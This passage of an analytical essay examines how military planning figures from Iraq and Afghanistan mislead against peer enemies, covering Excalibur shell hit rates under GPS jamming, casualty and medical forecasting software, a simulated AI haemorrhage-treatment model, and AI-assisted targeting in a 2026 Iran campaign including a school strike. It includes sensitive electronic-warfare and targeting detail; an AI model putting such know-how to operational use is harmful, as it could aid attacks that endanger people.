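A peer enemy can also make a military's knowledge of its own weapons unreliable. This can happen even with a hit rate, a single number calculated from past shots and about the simplest model that can be fitted to old records. The best-known example is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell guided by GPS. It worked well in Iraq and Afghanistan, but in Ukraine its success rate reportedly fell from about 70% to about 6%.

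### From a hit rate to a number of rounds

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a parked howitzer. Planners first rule out weapons that cannot reach it or that would endanger people nearby. For each remaining weapon they estimate *p*, the chance that one round succeeds. The commander decides on *P*, the chance of success that the whole attack should have. If the rounds are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the attack needs

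1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ *P*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

Software or a soldier with a calculator can easily do the arithmetic, but *p* is hard to estimate because it has to come from tests or earlier wars.

### How jamming makes a guided weapon miss

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. These signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive extremely weak, at around −127 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), according to *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. *Jamming JDAM* estimates that Russia's Zhitel jammer delivers between −53 and −56 dBm at 30 km. Every ten decibels is a tenfold increase in power, so the jamming would be at least 12 million times stronger than the satellite signal.

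Jamming overpowers the satellite signals, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. Military receivers can reject unencrypted signals, which makes spoofing harder, but a powerful jammer can still stop them from picking up the encrypted ones.

Guided weapons carry an inertial system as a backup to GPS. It measures the weapon's acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate how far the weapon has travelled. A constant acceleration error *b* puts the position wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds without GPS, so an error of 0.01 m/s² (an invented figure) causes a miss of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A jammer that blocks GPS early in the flight therefore causes a much larger miss than one that blocks only the last few seconds.

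The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, should land within 5 metres of its target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. An error of 30 metres may be acceptable against a warehouse but is too large against a trench. The Excalibur artillery shell has a further weakness, because it has to pick up a GPS signal after leaving the barrel. In the Army's early design, a shell that failed to pick up the signal would fly unguided to a spot the gunners had chosen for safety and would not explode.

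### Excalibur in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Excalibur shell's record in Iraq and Afghanistan is good, but the published percentages measure different things. Capt. Victor Scharstein, who commanded one of the first batteries to fire it in Iraq, reported a 92% success rate (Calloway 2008, *Picatinny's GPS-guided Excalibur artillery round deemed 'amazingly accurate' by troop*). He included only his own battery's fire and counted as a success any round that hit the target or had an effect on it. The whole Army had fired about 70 of the shells in Iraq by then.

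The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported a lower figure that year, 80% for more than 66 rounds, in *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*. It called this "effects on target" in the summary but "reliability" in the main text. These are different measures, because a shell that works perfectly can still have no effect on the enemy if the house it hits is empty.

By October 2010 DOT&E had records of 87 rounds in Iraq and 115 in Afghanistan, with 87% reliability in each country. The sampling error for all 202 rounds is about plus or minus five percentage points. The Army therefore had a fairly precise estimate of the shell's reliability in wars where the enemy hardly disrupted GPS. More data from the same wars would have narrowed the margin but would not have made the estimate more useful against Russia.

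In 2008, testers warned of "significant risk" that no version of Excalibur would perform as required under jamming, and the contractor redesigned the antennas and software. By 2014, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the newest version met the Army's 10-metre accuracy requirement with or without jamming, and its median miss was 2 metres. These results applied only to the jamming used in the tests, and the most likely explanation for the later drop in hit rates in Ukraine is that Russia's jamming was stronger or came from more directions. Ukraine may also have received some older shells.

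### Where the 70% and the 6% come from

The claim that Excalibur's success rate fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks comes from written testimony to a House subcommittee on 13 March 2024 by Daniel Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute (Patt, 2024, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*). The 70% was the shells' "efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used them. Patt credited the figures to Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, but did not give the number of rounds or explain what counted as a hit.

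Watling and Sylvia (2025) write in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* that 70% of the shells hit their intended target at first, and that most misses came from soldiers reporting the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, only 6% landed on target, which they attribute to Russian electronic warfare. They do not mention a six-week period, and they too give no sample size.

Patt's figure of six weeks from first use cannot be right, because the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* dates the shells' arrival to March 2022 and the first sudden misses to March 2023. Patt also spoke of "a few months" in remarks that Defense One (2024) reported in the same month as his six-week statement. Six weeks could be the time from the first effective jamming to the lowest hit rate, but that is not how Patt described it.

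Better evidence comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments, which The Washington Post obtained and reported on in May 2024. According to these assessments, Excalibur's hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% several months later. The Ukrainians measured it by watching where the shells landed. The exact rate is unclear, according to the assessments, because gunners fired far fewer shells towards the end and nobody saw where many of them landed. Crews had mostly given up on Excalibur by then because it took extra calculation and programming. Those who still fired it may have saved it for important targets, which Russia had more reason to protect with jammers.

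There is therefore good evidence for a steep fall, but not for the exact figure of 6%. If that figure came from three hits in 50 observed shots, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

### Two rounds or thirty-eight

The table applies the formula to each reported rate, for a 90% chance of at least one hit. It treats every rate as the chance of a hit, although the 87% is a reliability figure.

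| Rate per round | Origin | Rounds needed | Chance of a hit with two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | One battery in Iraq | 1 | 99% |
| 87% | Iraq and Afghanistan, to 2010 | 2 | 98% |
| 70% | Ukraine, first use | 2 | 91% |
| 50% | Ukraine, early 2023 (at least) | 4 | 75% |
| 10% | Ukraine, later in 2023 (at most) | 22 | 19% |
| 6% | Ukraine, August 2023 | 38 | 12% |

A staff that kept using 70% would fire two shells expecting a 91% chance of success, but the actual chance would be 12%. When *p* is low, small changes in it also greatly change the number of rounds needed. In the invented sample of 50 shots, the number needed could be anywhere from 13 to about 180 across the plausible range of hit rates.

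Nobody would fire 38 Excaliburs at a howitzer. The Ukrainians switched to other weapons, and in January 2024 their command asked for old M26 rockets, which have no guidance to jam and scatter small bombs over a wide area. An outdated hit rate does most harm when planners are choosing a weapon, because it can make the wrong one look best. It could also distort an estimate of the danger to civilians, since a bomb that misses its target may land near them.

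None of these accounts shows that planning software used the older hit rates. DOT&E discusses the Army's artillery software, but only matters such as how it spaces aim points and what an observer can request. The calculation shows how a calibrated number can become outdated, but it isn't evidence that a program misled anyone in Ukraine.

In machine learning, the effect of jamming would be called concept shift, because the same shell fired at the same kind of target now has a different chance of success. Adding jamming as an input to the model would help only if the records contained enough jammed shots, and the records from Iraq and Afghanistan had hardly any.

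### Why more shells may not help

The figure of 38 shells also assumes that each shot hits or misses independently, but jamming makes shells miss together. Suppose a jammer covers the target on most missions and makes every shell miss, while on the rest each shell keeps its earlier 70% chance of hitting. An average hit rate of 6% would then mean that about 9% of missions were free of jamming. Firing 38 shells would give a 9% chance of at least one hit instead of 90%, and firing more would not raise it.

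In that case a commander should fire one shell and see whether it hits. If it does, the target is evidently not jammed, and the next shell has a 70% chance of hitting. If it misses, the next shell's chance falls to about 2%, and the commander would do better to look for the jammer. A powerful jammer is easy to locate because its signal is so strong, and Ukrainian forces have sometimes attacked jammers with drones before firing their GPS-guided rockets.

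Jamming is patchy in practice, but misses do seem to have come in clusters. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, describes weeks in which Ukrainian gunners recorded no Excalibur hits. At Bakhmut, a battalion commander flying a reconnaissance drone watched every HIMARS rocket in a strike miss. Those rockets also use GPS.

The independence assumption was doubtful even before the jamming started. If an observer reports the wrong coordinates, a second shell will land in the same wrong place. Suppose each shell works 87% of the time, as in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the coordinates are right 80% of the time. One shell then succeeds about 70% of the time, which matches the early rate in Ukraine, but two succeed only 79% of the time, not the 91% that independence would imply. Firing more shells could not raise the success rate above 80%, so it could never reach the commander's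 90%.

### Repairs on both sides

Ukraine first used the extended-range JDAM, which has wings and can glide up to 80 km, in February 2023. Russian jamming cut its success rate within weeks, and bombs missed by 20 metres to 1.2 km. Inertial guidance alone should have brought them within about 30 metres of their targets. Errors build up over a longer glide, but even tripling the time without GPS would increase the miss to only about 270 metres. The worst misses probably had another cause, such as false signals or a wrong starting position caused by jamming of the aircraft's own navigation.

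The JDAM's manufacturer delivered guidance systems more resistant to jamming in May 2023. Russia added countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year. The JDAM is a more encouraging case than Excalibur because the fix worked, though no single hit rate would have been accurate for all of 2023.

Hit rates also depended on how a weapon was launched. Nearly 90% of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the Ukrainian assessments, while a version adapted for ground launchers proved ineffective. A planner who used the air-dropped bomb's hit rate to predict the ground-launched version's would have greatly overestimated it, even in the same war against the same enemy.

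Russia has had to solve the same problem, because Ukraine jams its guided bombs. A receiver with several antenna elements can combine their signals to cancel interference from a particular direction. *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (Texty.org.ua, 2026) reports that Russia has replaced four-element antennas with 16-element ones and fits some bombs with two of these. Jamming all 32 elements would take interference from at least 32 directions at once.

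The Ukrainian journalists compared satellite images of two areas near the front. In 2025, Russian bombs hit treelines, where soldiers often dig in, 1.3 times as often as random bombing would have. In 2026, they hit them between almost 2 and 3.5 times as often. If treelines covered, say, 5% of the ground, the share of bombs hitting them would have risen from 6.5% to between about 10% and 17.5%. These ratios don't measure a hit rate, because nobody outside the Russian air force knows what each bomb was aimed at, and they would also rise if pilots chose treelines more often. But Ukrainian soldiers also report improved accuracy, and better antennas are a plausible reason for it.

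The US Army is still working out how to reproduce such conditions at home. In June 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the service would look into adding jamming to test ranges, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*. More realistic tests would give planners a better starting value for *p*, though planners would still need to replace it quickly once a war began.

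A program that estimated the hit rate by adding new shots to the old records, with equal weight for every shot, would adjust far too slowly. The records from Iraq and Afghanistan cover 202 rounds, about 176 of them successful. Ten straight misses in a new war would lower the estimate only from 87% to 83%, and it would take 150 straight misses to lower it to 50%. If the program instead counted the entire old record as ten shots, ten misses would bring the estimate below 50%.

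## Casualty forecasts and medical decision aids

Medical planners also begin with a rate from earlier wars. They estimate how many soldiers per thousand will be wounded each day, then work out how many beds, surgeons and units of blood the force should bring. If the rate is too low, surgeons run out of blood. They can also run out when the rate is right, if patients arrive later or with different injuries than the plan assumed.

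### From a casualty rate to beds and blood

The Pentagon's accredited software for forecasting casualties and medical needs is the Medical Planners' Toolkit, which the U.S. Navy describes as four linked programs. A planner enters the operation day by day into the Casualty Rate Estimation Tool (CREstT), which estimates the daily number of wounded, sick and accidentally injured troops. A set of tables, the Patient Condition Occurrence Frequency tool, then divides those patients among diagnoses according to how common each was in past operations. This produces a "patient stream", a forecast of how many patients with each condition will arrive each day. The other two programs use it to calculate the operating rooms, intensive-care and ward beds, evacuation, blood and supplies needed.

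In simplified form,

patients a day with condition *k* = *r* × (*N* / 1,000) × *q*ₖ

where *r* is the number of wounded per 1,000 troops a day, *N* is the size of the force and *q*ₖ is the share of patients with that condition. Multiplying daily admissions by the average stay in days gives the average number of occupied beds. The plan can therefore fail if *r*, *q*ₖ or the length of stay comes from the wrong kind of war.

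Casualty rates on the worst days can be far above the average, so planners usually prepare for a high percentile. *A Statistical Approach for Estimating Casualty Rates During Combat Operations* (Zouris, D'Souza and Wing, 2013) gives rates for Marine units in four periods of fighting. In the second battle of Fallujah, in late 2004, an average of 1.04 per 1,000 troops were wounded each day, but on the worst 5% of days the rate was about 4.5 or higher.

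The lowest of the four averages, 0.14, came from the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, when the Marines fought a regular army. A single battalion in Afghanistan in 2011 had a rate of 1.02. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the invasion figure covers a force of 49,000 and the researchers picked periods with many casualties. Even so, the label "major combat" is not enough to predict a casualty rate, which also depends on how well the other army fights.

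### The 2020 revision of CREstT

CREstT used to take its basic casualty rates from seven data points, four of them from Iraq and Afghanistan. Afghanistan in 2010 stood for "light" fighting, Vietnam and Korea for "moderate", Fallujah for "heavy" and the 1968 battle of Hue for "intense". The planner chose an intensity, and the software multiplied the rate for that intensity by factors for region, terrain, climate and force size.

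In 2020 the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego proposed a replacement. D'Souza, Zouris and colleagues collected data on 291 operations for *Forecasting Wounded-In-Action Casualty Rates for Ground Combat Operations*. Forty were from the Second World War, 44 from Korea, 124 from Vietnam, 39 from Iraq, 28 from Afghanistan and 16 from smaller interventions such as Grenada. Less than a quarter of the operations were from Iraq and Afghanistan.

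The researchers fitted several kinds of model to 70% of the operations and kept the other 87 for testing. They chose ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls its coefficients towards zero so that it doesn't fit the quirks of the data too closely. With *D* for the length of the operation in days, the formula is

ln(*r*) = 4.10 − 0.158 ln(*N*) − 0.463 ln(*D*) + adjustments.

The adjustments depend on the type of operation, the terrain, the climate, the enemy's capability and whether the force is attacking or defending. The capability adjustment is zero for a near-peer enemy and −0.74, which roughly halves the rate, for an asymmetric one such as the Taliban. The adjustment for peace operations, −3.0, is an expert guess because the researchers had no combat data for such operations.

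On the 87 test operations, the typical error was 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, compared with a factor of about 3 for the old CREstT. This is a real improvement, but predicting a new war would be harder. The researchers chose the test operations at random, so the training data usually included others from the same war. A harder test would leave out Korea altogether and check whether a model trained on the other wars could predict it. The researchers report no such test.

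The researchers acknowledge that their newest data on near-peer enemies are from the Korean War. This also makes the enemy adjustment hard to interpret. Near-peer enemies appear only in the older wars and asymmetric enemies mostly in recent ones, so the −0.74 may partly reflect body armour, different weapons and other changes after 1953.

The formula may also underestimate rates in any war, because it predicts the average logarithm of the rate, and converting that back gives a value closer to the median than the mean. If the errors are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, the true mean is about 40% higher than this value.

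### One brigade in two wars

The table applies the 2020 formula to a hypothetical brigade of 4,000 that attacks for 30 days with all its troops near the front, both in a war like Afghanistan and in major combat. The later rows use two figures from *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality* (Kotwal, Howard and colleagues, 2015), a study of American casualties in Afghanistan. After mid-2009, about 53% of the wounded there did not return to duty within three days. Of the more seriously hurt, 14% received a massive transfusion, meaning at least ten units of red blood cells in 24 hours. The operating time and the lengths of stay are invented.

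| | Afghanistan-like | Major combat |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Asymmetric enemy, counterinsurgency, hot, rugged | Near-peer enemy, offensive, temperate, rolling hills |
| Wounded per 1,000 troops a day | 0.60 | 3.35 |
| Wounded in 30 days | 72 | 402 |
| Patients needing more than three days' care | 38 | 212 |
| Hours of surgery a day, at three hours a patient | 4 | 21 |
| Red cells for massive transfusions, in units | At least 50 | At least 300 |
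| Beds in use if patients leave after two days | 2.5 | 14 |
| Beds in use if patients leave after seven days | 9 | 49 |

A planner who assumed the casualty rate and evacuation speed seen in Afghanistan would send two or three beds. Major combat with slow evacuation would require 49 beds, about twenty times as many, because the higher casualty rate is multiplied by the longer stay per patient.

The major-combat brigade has 5.6 times as many wounded, but the stronger enemy accounts for a factor of only 2.1. The type of operation accounts for another factor of 1.8 and the gentler terrain for 1.5. A planner who changed only the enemy setting would forecast 151 wounded instead of 402. The planner can also set which side has the advantage. The major-combat forecast is 279 if the United States has the advantage and 648 if the enemy does.

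Planners need not rely on the counterinsurgency records, because the software lets them choose a different kind of enemy and includes data from older wars. But the older data can also mislead. For troops in the rear, the model multiplies the near-peer rate by 0.07, a figure from Korea, and the asymmetric rate by 0.31. The resulting rate for the rear is almost as low in major combat (0.23 wounded per 1,000 troops a day) as in Afghanistan (0.19). Russian and Ukrainian drones and missiles now reach far behind the front, so the Korean multiplier is probably much too low.

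### Why survival figures depend on evacuation

A forecast of how many soldiers will be wounded does not predict how many will survive. The main American record of survival among the wounded is the military's trauma registry. *Patterns of Anatomic Injury in Critically Injured Combat Casualties* counts 83,839 casualties in the registry but takes its 5,344 battle deaths from a separate system run by military medical examiners. Many of the dead never reached a hospital. A model trained only on hospital patients could therefore predict a high survival rate in a war where most of the badly wounded die waiting for transport.

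In June 2009 Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, ordered that helicopters bring critically injured troops to a treatment facility within 60 minutes of the call, instead of the previous goal of two hours. Kotwal and colleagues studied 21,089 American casualties in Afghanistan between 2001 and March 2014. After the order, the median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43, and the share of all casualties who died fell from 13.7% to 7.6%. Nearly all of the improvement was in deaths before reaching a treatment facility, which fell from 16.0% to 9.9% of the more serious casualties. The death rate among those who reached one stayed at about 4%.

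The researchers estimate that the order saved 359 lives. They extended the earlier downward trend in deaths to predict a rate of 10.3% for the whole war by the end of the study, and compared this with the actual rate of 8.6%. The confidence interval for the prediction is 8.7% to 11.9%, so the order may have saved anywhere from about 20 to 700 lives.

Faster helicopters very likely saved lives, but they cannot account for the whole improvement, because other things changed too. More of the later casualties had light wounds, with 47% back on duty within three days compared with 34% before. Excluding these patients, the death rate fell from 19.5% to 13.8%, a drop of 29% instead of 44%. Surgeons also gave massive transfusions to about twice the share of seriously hurt patients. The death rate roughly halved in Iraq too, from 20.4% to 10.1%, according to *Military medical research on internal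 diseases in modern warfare*, although most of the American fighting there took place before Gates's order.

A machine-learning model trained on the same records could make badly wrong predictions. Among the 4,542 patients with detailed data, 10.9% of those who arrived within an hour died, compared with 8.4% of those who took longer. Crews had flown the worst cases fastest. A model trained only on transport times and outcomes would therefore predict better survival as evacuation slowed. Among critically injured patients, after adjustment for severity and period, faster transport was associated with lower mortality. In this group, 25.7% of patients transported within an hour died before treatment, compared with 30.2% of the rest.

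Even a model that adjusted for severity would be of little use for predicting the effects of a ten-hour wait, because the records probably contain very few waits that long. Long waits were normal in earlier wars. *Regenerative medicine and war* gives average waits of about 12.5 hours in the Second World War and 5 hours in Korea, and reports that waits often exceeded 8 hours in the Falklands.

Waits like these have returned in Ukraine. *Military medicine in transparent large-scale combat operations* (Chevalley, Mattsson and Sandström, 2026) cites analyses of large wars that describe delays of 8 to 12 hours. Bohdan Zhuravel, a surgeon with Ukraine's 14th Brigade, told Radio Svoboda that evacuation used to take hours and now takes so long that even days are too short a unit to measure it. *15-kilometer flight into kill zone* (Mukhina, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a soldier who had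 lost a foot was stranded near the Russian border for 57 days before a drone flew him out.

Evacuation in Ukraine has been fast in at least some places and periods. *Management of thoracoabdominal gunshot injuries by using minimally invasive surgery* describes a group of patients in Ukrainian field hospitals, of whom one (3%) died. The surgeons attribute the low mortality partly to evacuation within an hour. The group was small and included only patients who had lived long enough to reach surgery, but a planner who assumed a ten-hour wait for everyone would also be wrong.

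### Injuries and illnesses in Iraq and Ukraine

The mix of patients can change within a single war. In *Redefining Projections of Disease and Nonbattle Injury Patient Condition Code Distributions*, Zouris, Wade and Magno (2006) compared the conditions of 16,069 American troops who needed hospital-level care for disease or nonbattle injury during three periods of the Iraq war. Injuries made up 37.5% of cases during major combat in March and April 2003, 25.8% over the next four months, and 22.0% in 2004–05. Muscle and joint disorders rose from 10.7% to 13.2% and then 19.2% over the same periods.

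A planner who used the 2004–05 figures for an invasion would expect 220 injuries per 1,000 such patients instead of 375. The hospital could then have too few staff and supplies to treat fractures. Some of the difference may come from which troops were in the data. Injuries made up 41.3% of Marines' cases, a much higher share than for other troops, and the 2003 figures came partly from a Navy and Marine Corps registry. The Toolkit's tables include differences between phases and services, so a planner can at least choose the phase that fits.

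The types of battle wounds may shift too. Explosions, often from improvised bombs, caused most combat injuries in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Combat injury profiles among U.S. military personnel who survived serious wounds*. Jin, Kurian and colleagues (2025) report in *A model to simulate human cardio-respiratory responses to airway obstruction* that penetrating wounds to the head and neck account for up to 25% of casualties among Ukrainian and Israeli forces. They consider such wounds increasingly common, but 25% is the top of a range. A planner who expected more of these wounds would send more equipment for keeping airways open and more people who can use it.

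Slow evacuation can also lead to amputations. A tourniquet stops bleeding from a limb, but the limb may die after several hours without blood. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's Medical Evacuations Go Airborne*, reports that thousands of Ukrainian troops have lost limbs while trapped at the front. Beerbaum, White and Henderson (2025), in *Tourniquet Management Beyond the Golden Hour*, argue that rapid evacuation in recent American wars often hid the danger of leaving unnecessary tourniquets on. In a war with slower evacuation, medics would have to check each tourniquet and replace it with a bandage where they could. A table of injuries from Afghanistan would therefore underestimate amputations in such a war, even if the original wounds were the same.

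### An AI model for bleeding patients

US military researchers are also building software to help medics decide whom to treat and how. One of the best-documented examples predicts how a bleeding patient will respond to blood or other fluids. *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties* (Jin, Frock and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that uses ten minutes of a patient's heart rate and blood pressure to predict both for the next hour under four treatments, ranging from no fluid to two units. The software compares the predictions and recommends who should get the fluid.

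The researchers simulated all the patients because too few of the registry's tens of thousands of casualties had minute-by-minute vital signs with carefully labelled treatments. They used 74 equations for the heart, blood vessels and lungs, varying the numbers to represent different people. The AI's choices restored up to 46% more simulated casualties to healthy vital signs than the military's existing transfusion rules did.

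That figure is the best result across several scenarios, and the same equations generated both the training patients and the test patients. It shows that the network learned those equations well, but not that the software would help a wounded soldier. The researchers call the benefits theoretical.

The team checked the original version of the equations against outside human and animal data on bleeding, then extended it to blocked airways in the 2025 paper, using six human studies and two pig studies. The human studies covered changes in oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, while the data on blocked airways and on bleeding followed by changes in breathing came from pigs. The extended version's typical error for systolic blood pressure was 11.6 mmHg. The military's rules treat 100 mmHg as the bottom of the healthy range, so an error of that size could make a patient whose pressure was really 105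 appear to be below it, at 93.

The physiology should mostly carry over to another war, since losing a litre of blood has much the same effect in Ukraine as in Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Army's *Shifting the Paradigm*, bleeding from explosive and penetrating wounds is still the most common lethal injury, as it has been for a century. But the simulated patients all start with healthy vital signs, unlike a soldier who has lain cold and thirsty in a trench for two days.

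The assumptions about treatment are much less likely to hold. The model contains no patient records from Iraq or Afghanistan, but recent wars influenced its treatment schedule. In the simulations, someone applies a tourniquet within 15 minutes, a limit based partly on average times in recent conflicts, and the tourniquet stops the bleeding completely. Fluids start within half an hour of the injury, as military guidelines recommend. Every simulation ends within 90 minutes, so the network was not trained on any patient whom no one could reach for eight hours.

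The model also covers only bleeding that a tourniquet can stop, so it does not apply to a wound deep in the abdomen. It treats all fluids alike, counting saline the same as whole blood, although the difference would matter a great deal to a medic who had run out of blood.

Simulated patients have one big advantage over old records, because developers can change the schedule and train again without waiting for data from another war. They could simulate an eight-hour delay now, but the result would be hard to check. The equations describe circulation and breathing but not infection or muscle dying under a tourniquet, which could determine whether a patient survives a delay that long.

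### The dispute over the "golden day"

R Adams Cowley, a surgeon in Baltimore, coined the phrase "golden hour" to encourage doctors to treat badly injured patients quickly. Some in the US Army now want to extend that window to about a day, with better care near the front to keep casualties alive until a surgeon is available. The U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *USAISR Hosts a Medical Science, Technology Innovation Virtual Summit* describes a 2021 meeting that emphasised turning the "Golden Hour" into the "Golden Day".

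Col. Jay Johannigman, a trauma surgeon in the Army Reserve who supports the change, called the 60-minute rule a myth that harms planning for future wars, according to AUSA's *Surgeon Calls 'Golden Hour' a Myth*. He is right that 60 minutes is not a biological threshold, and Kotwal and colleagues concede that proof of the golden hour has "remained elusive". Their data also suggest that blood matters at least as much as speed. Of the critically injured who received a transfusion, 6.8% died before reaching treatment, compared with 51.0% of those who did not. The benefit of transfusion is smaller than that gap, though, because people who died within minutes had no chance to receive blood.

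Opponents argue that calling the first day a "golden day" does not make it safer to go without surgery. Chevalley and colleagues cite a paper by Dilday and others whose title calls the golden day a myth. *Revised french military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* treats early transfusion as a way to gain time, but not as a replacement for surgical control of bleeding.

Task & Purpose's *The risks of prolonged casualty care for conventional forces* opposes plans to hold casualties near the front for up to 72 hours, partly on tactical grounds. A group of patients with ventilators and monitors cannot move, and it gives off heat and radio signals that enemy drones can find. Nursing the wounded also takes soldiers away from fighting. Combat medics get 16 weeks of initial training, while the doctors and nurses who normally do this work have years. The article favors faster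 evacuation and better first aid. It cites earlier studies in which almost half of casualties had no record of pain relief, and only 1% to 5% of those eligible received a drug that reduces bleeding. Some of this may be due to poor record-keeping, which would be a problem for anyone training a model on the records.

Their alternative works only if evacuation is possible, and they acknowledge that medics may have to hold patients when it isn't. Brig. Gen. Anthony McQueen, then head of Army medical research, told Task & Purpose that the most fundamental change would be distance, and that the wounded would be far from surgery and could not be flown out quickly.

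Much of the disagreement arises because people have different patients in mind. Someone with a broken leg and no serious bleeding may well survive a day with antibiotics and a competent medic. Someone bleeding inside the chest or abdomen often cannot, because a tourniquet won't stop the bleeding, and Kotwal and colleagues note that most potentially preventable deaths involve bleeding from the torso. The golden day is a sensible research goal, but entering it in a planning tool would be dangerous if the software still used survival rates from patients who had reached a hospital in 43 minutes.

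Chevalley and colleagues propose that planners treat evacuation time as a range and test each plan against delays of 8 to 12 hours. This seems clearly better than planning around a single time, whether an hour or a day. But their analysis used no patient data, so planners cannot use it to estimate how many more soldiers would die with each hour of delay.

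## The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States has now used the Maven Smart System in a large air war of its own. Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the joint attack with Israel on Iran, began at 1:15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February 2026, mid-morning in Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign provides limited evidence about whether tools developed for Iraq and Afghanistan work against a state with a regular army, ballistic missiles and air defences, because most of the targets were probably sites on a list prepared in advance, and nobody has published how accurate the software was on them.

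### The pace of the strikes

O'Connor writes that the count of targets reached 13,000 at the one-month mark, but the official figures put it about a week later. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reported about 6,000 targets in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and more than 13,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 6 April, the 38th day. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports another release, from 1 April. The last column of the table is calculated from these totals.

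| Up to | Targets struck | Average per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | 420 |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 1 April | More than 12,300 | 325 |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | 140 |

The totals are rounded, so the averages for the last two periods are approximate. Even so, the pace on the first day was more than twice that of the next two weeks. For comparison, Task Force 714 carried out about ten raids a day in Iraq in August 2006.

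According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, Anthropic's language model Claude added a reasoning layer to Maven. Lattice, software from the weapons company Anduril, merged data from sensors. Much of the software in this campaign was therefore not a drone-video detector. A general language model learns mostly from text, so any mistakes Claude made over Iran are unlikely to come from footage of Afghan villages.

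The bombing did not end the war. The Associated Press' *US strikes Iran after Strait of Hormuz drone attack, testing fragile ceasefire* (2026) reported that US forces hit missile, drone and radar sites in June, a week into a ceasefire, after an attack on a cargo ship. CBS News' *Iran War Latest* described a new wave of strikes in July. On 18 November Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Iran claimed to have struck a US base in Kuwait for the first time in nearly three months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded.

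### Lists of sites instead of hunts for people

Because a missile depot stays in one place, analysts can record its coordinates and purpose years before a war, whereas they had to find an insurgent again every time he moved. Planners can also decide in peacetime which weapon would destroy the depot. Once the war starts, software helps to rank the recorded targets and assign them to aircraft and ships, and people approve the result.

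The reviewer also has a different question to answer, mainly whether a building is still what it was when somebody last checked, rather than who a man is and who lives with him. Each target takes much less work to review, but there are far more targets.

The number of people who reviewed targets in 2026 is not public. If twenty people, the size of the targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, each worked a 12-hour shift on the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target, with only one person looking at each. A staff of 2,000, like the one in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, would have had 24 person-hours per target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for operators to review a target package is "exceedingly small".

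The limited time for checking each target is easier to explain later in the war than at the start. The United States chose when to attack, so its staff could have checked the sites on the opening target list in the weeks before. If they had only minutes for each site, that was mostly because the list was long or the staff was small, rather than because Iran forced them to hurry.

LatestLY, an Indian news site, quotes Gen. Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic" ones that emerged in real time. That is about 31%. The other 9,000 or so were presumably sites that planners had picked beforehand. When a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel, there is no old file on it that could be out of date, but there is also no time to watch it for days.

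Old files are a hazard at this scale even if very few of them are wrong. Suppose a fraction *h* of military sites turns to civilian use each year and nobody updates the records. After *t* years, the share that has gone wrong is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If *h* is one in a thousand, an invented but modest figure, about 1% of ten-year-old records are wrong. Among 9,000 sites, that would be 90 where a planner expects soldiers but would find civilians. In a campaign of ten raids a day, the same error rate would produce one wrong address every ten days, but the raiders would discover the error on arrival and could turn back, which a cruise missile cannot do.

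### The strike on the Minab school

In the opening hour of the war, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children as young as six were in class. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

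Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175 on 11 March, and Livingstone gave at least 168 two weeks later. O'Connor's figure of 156 comes from Minab's prosecutor. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) lists the prosecutor's categories: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one short of the prosecutor's total. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

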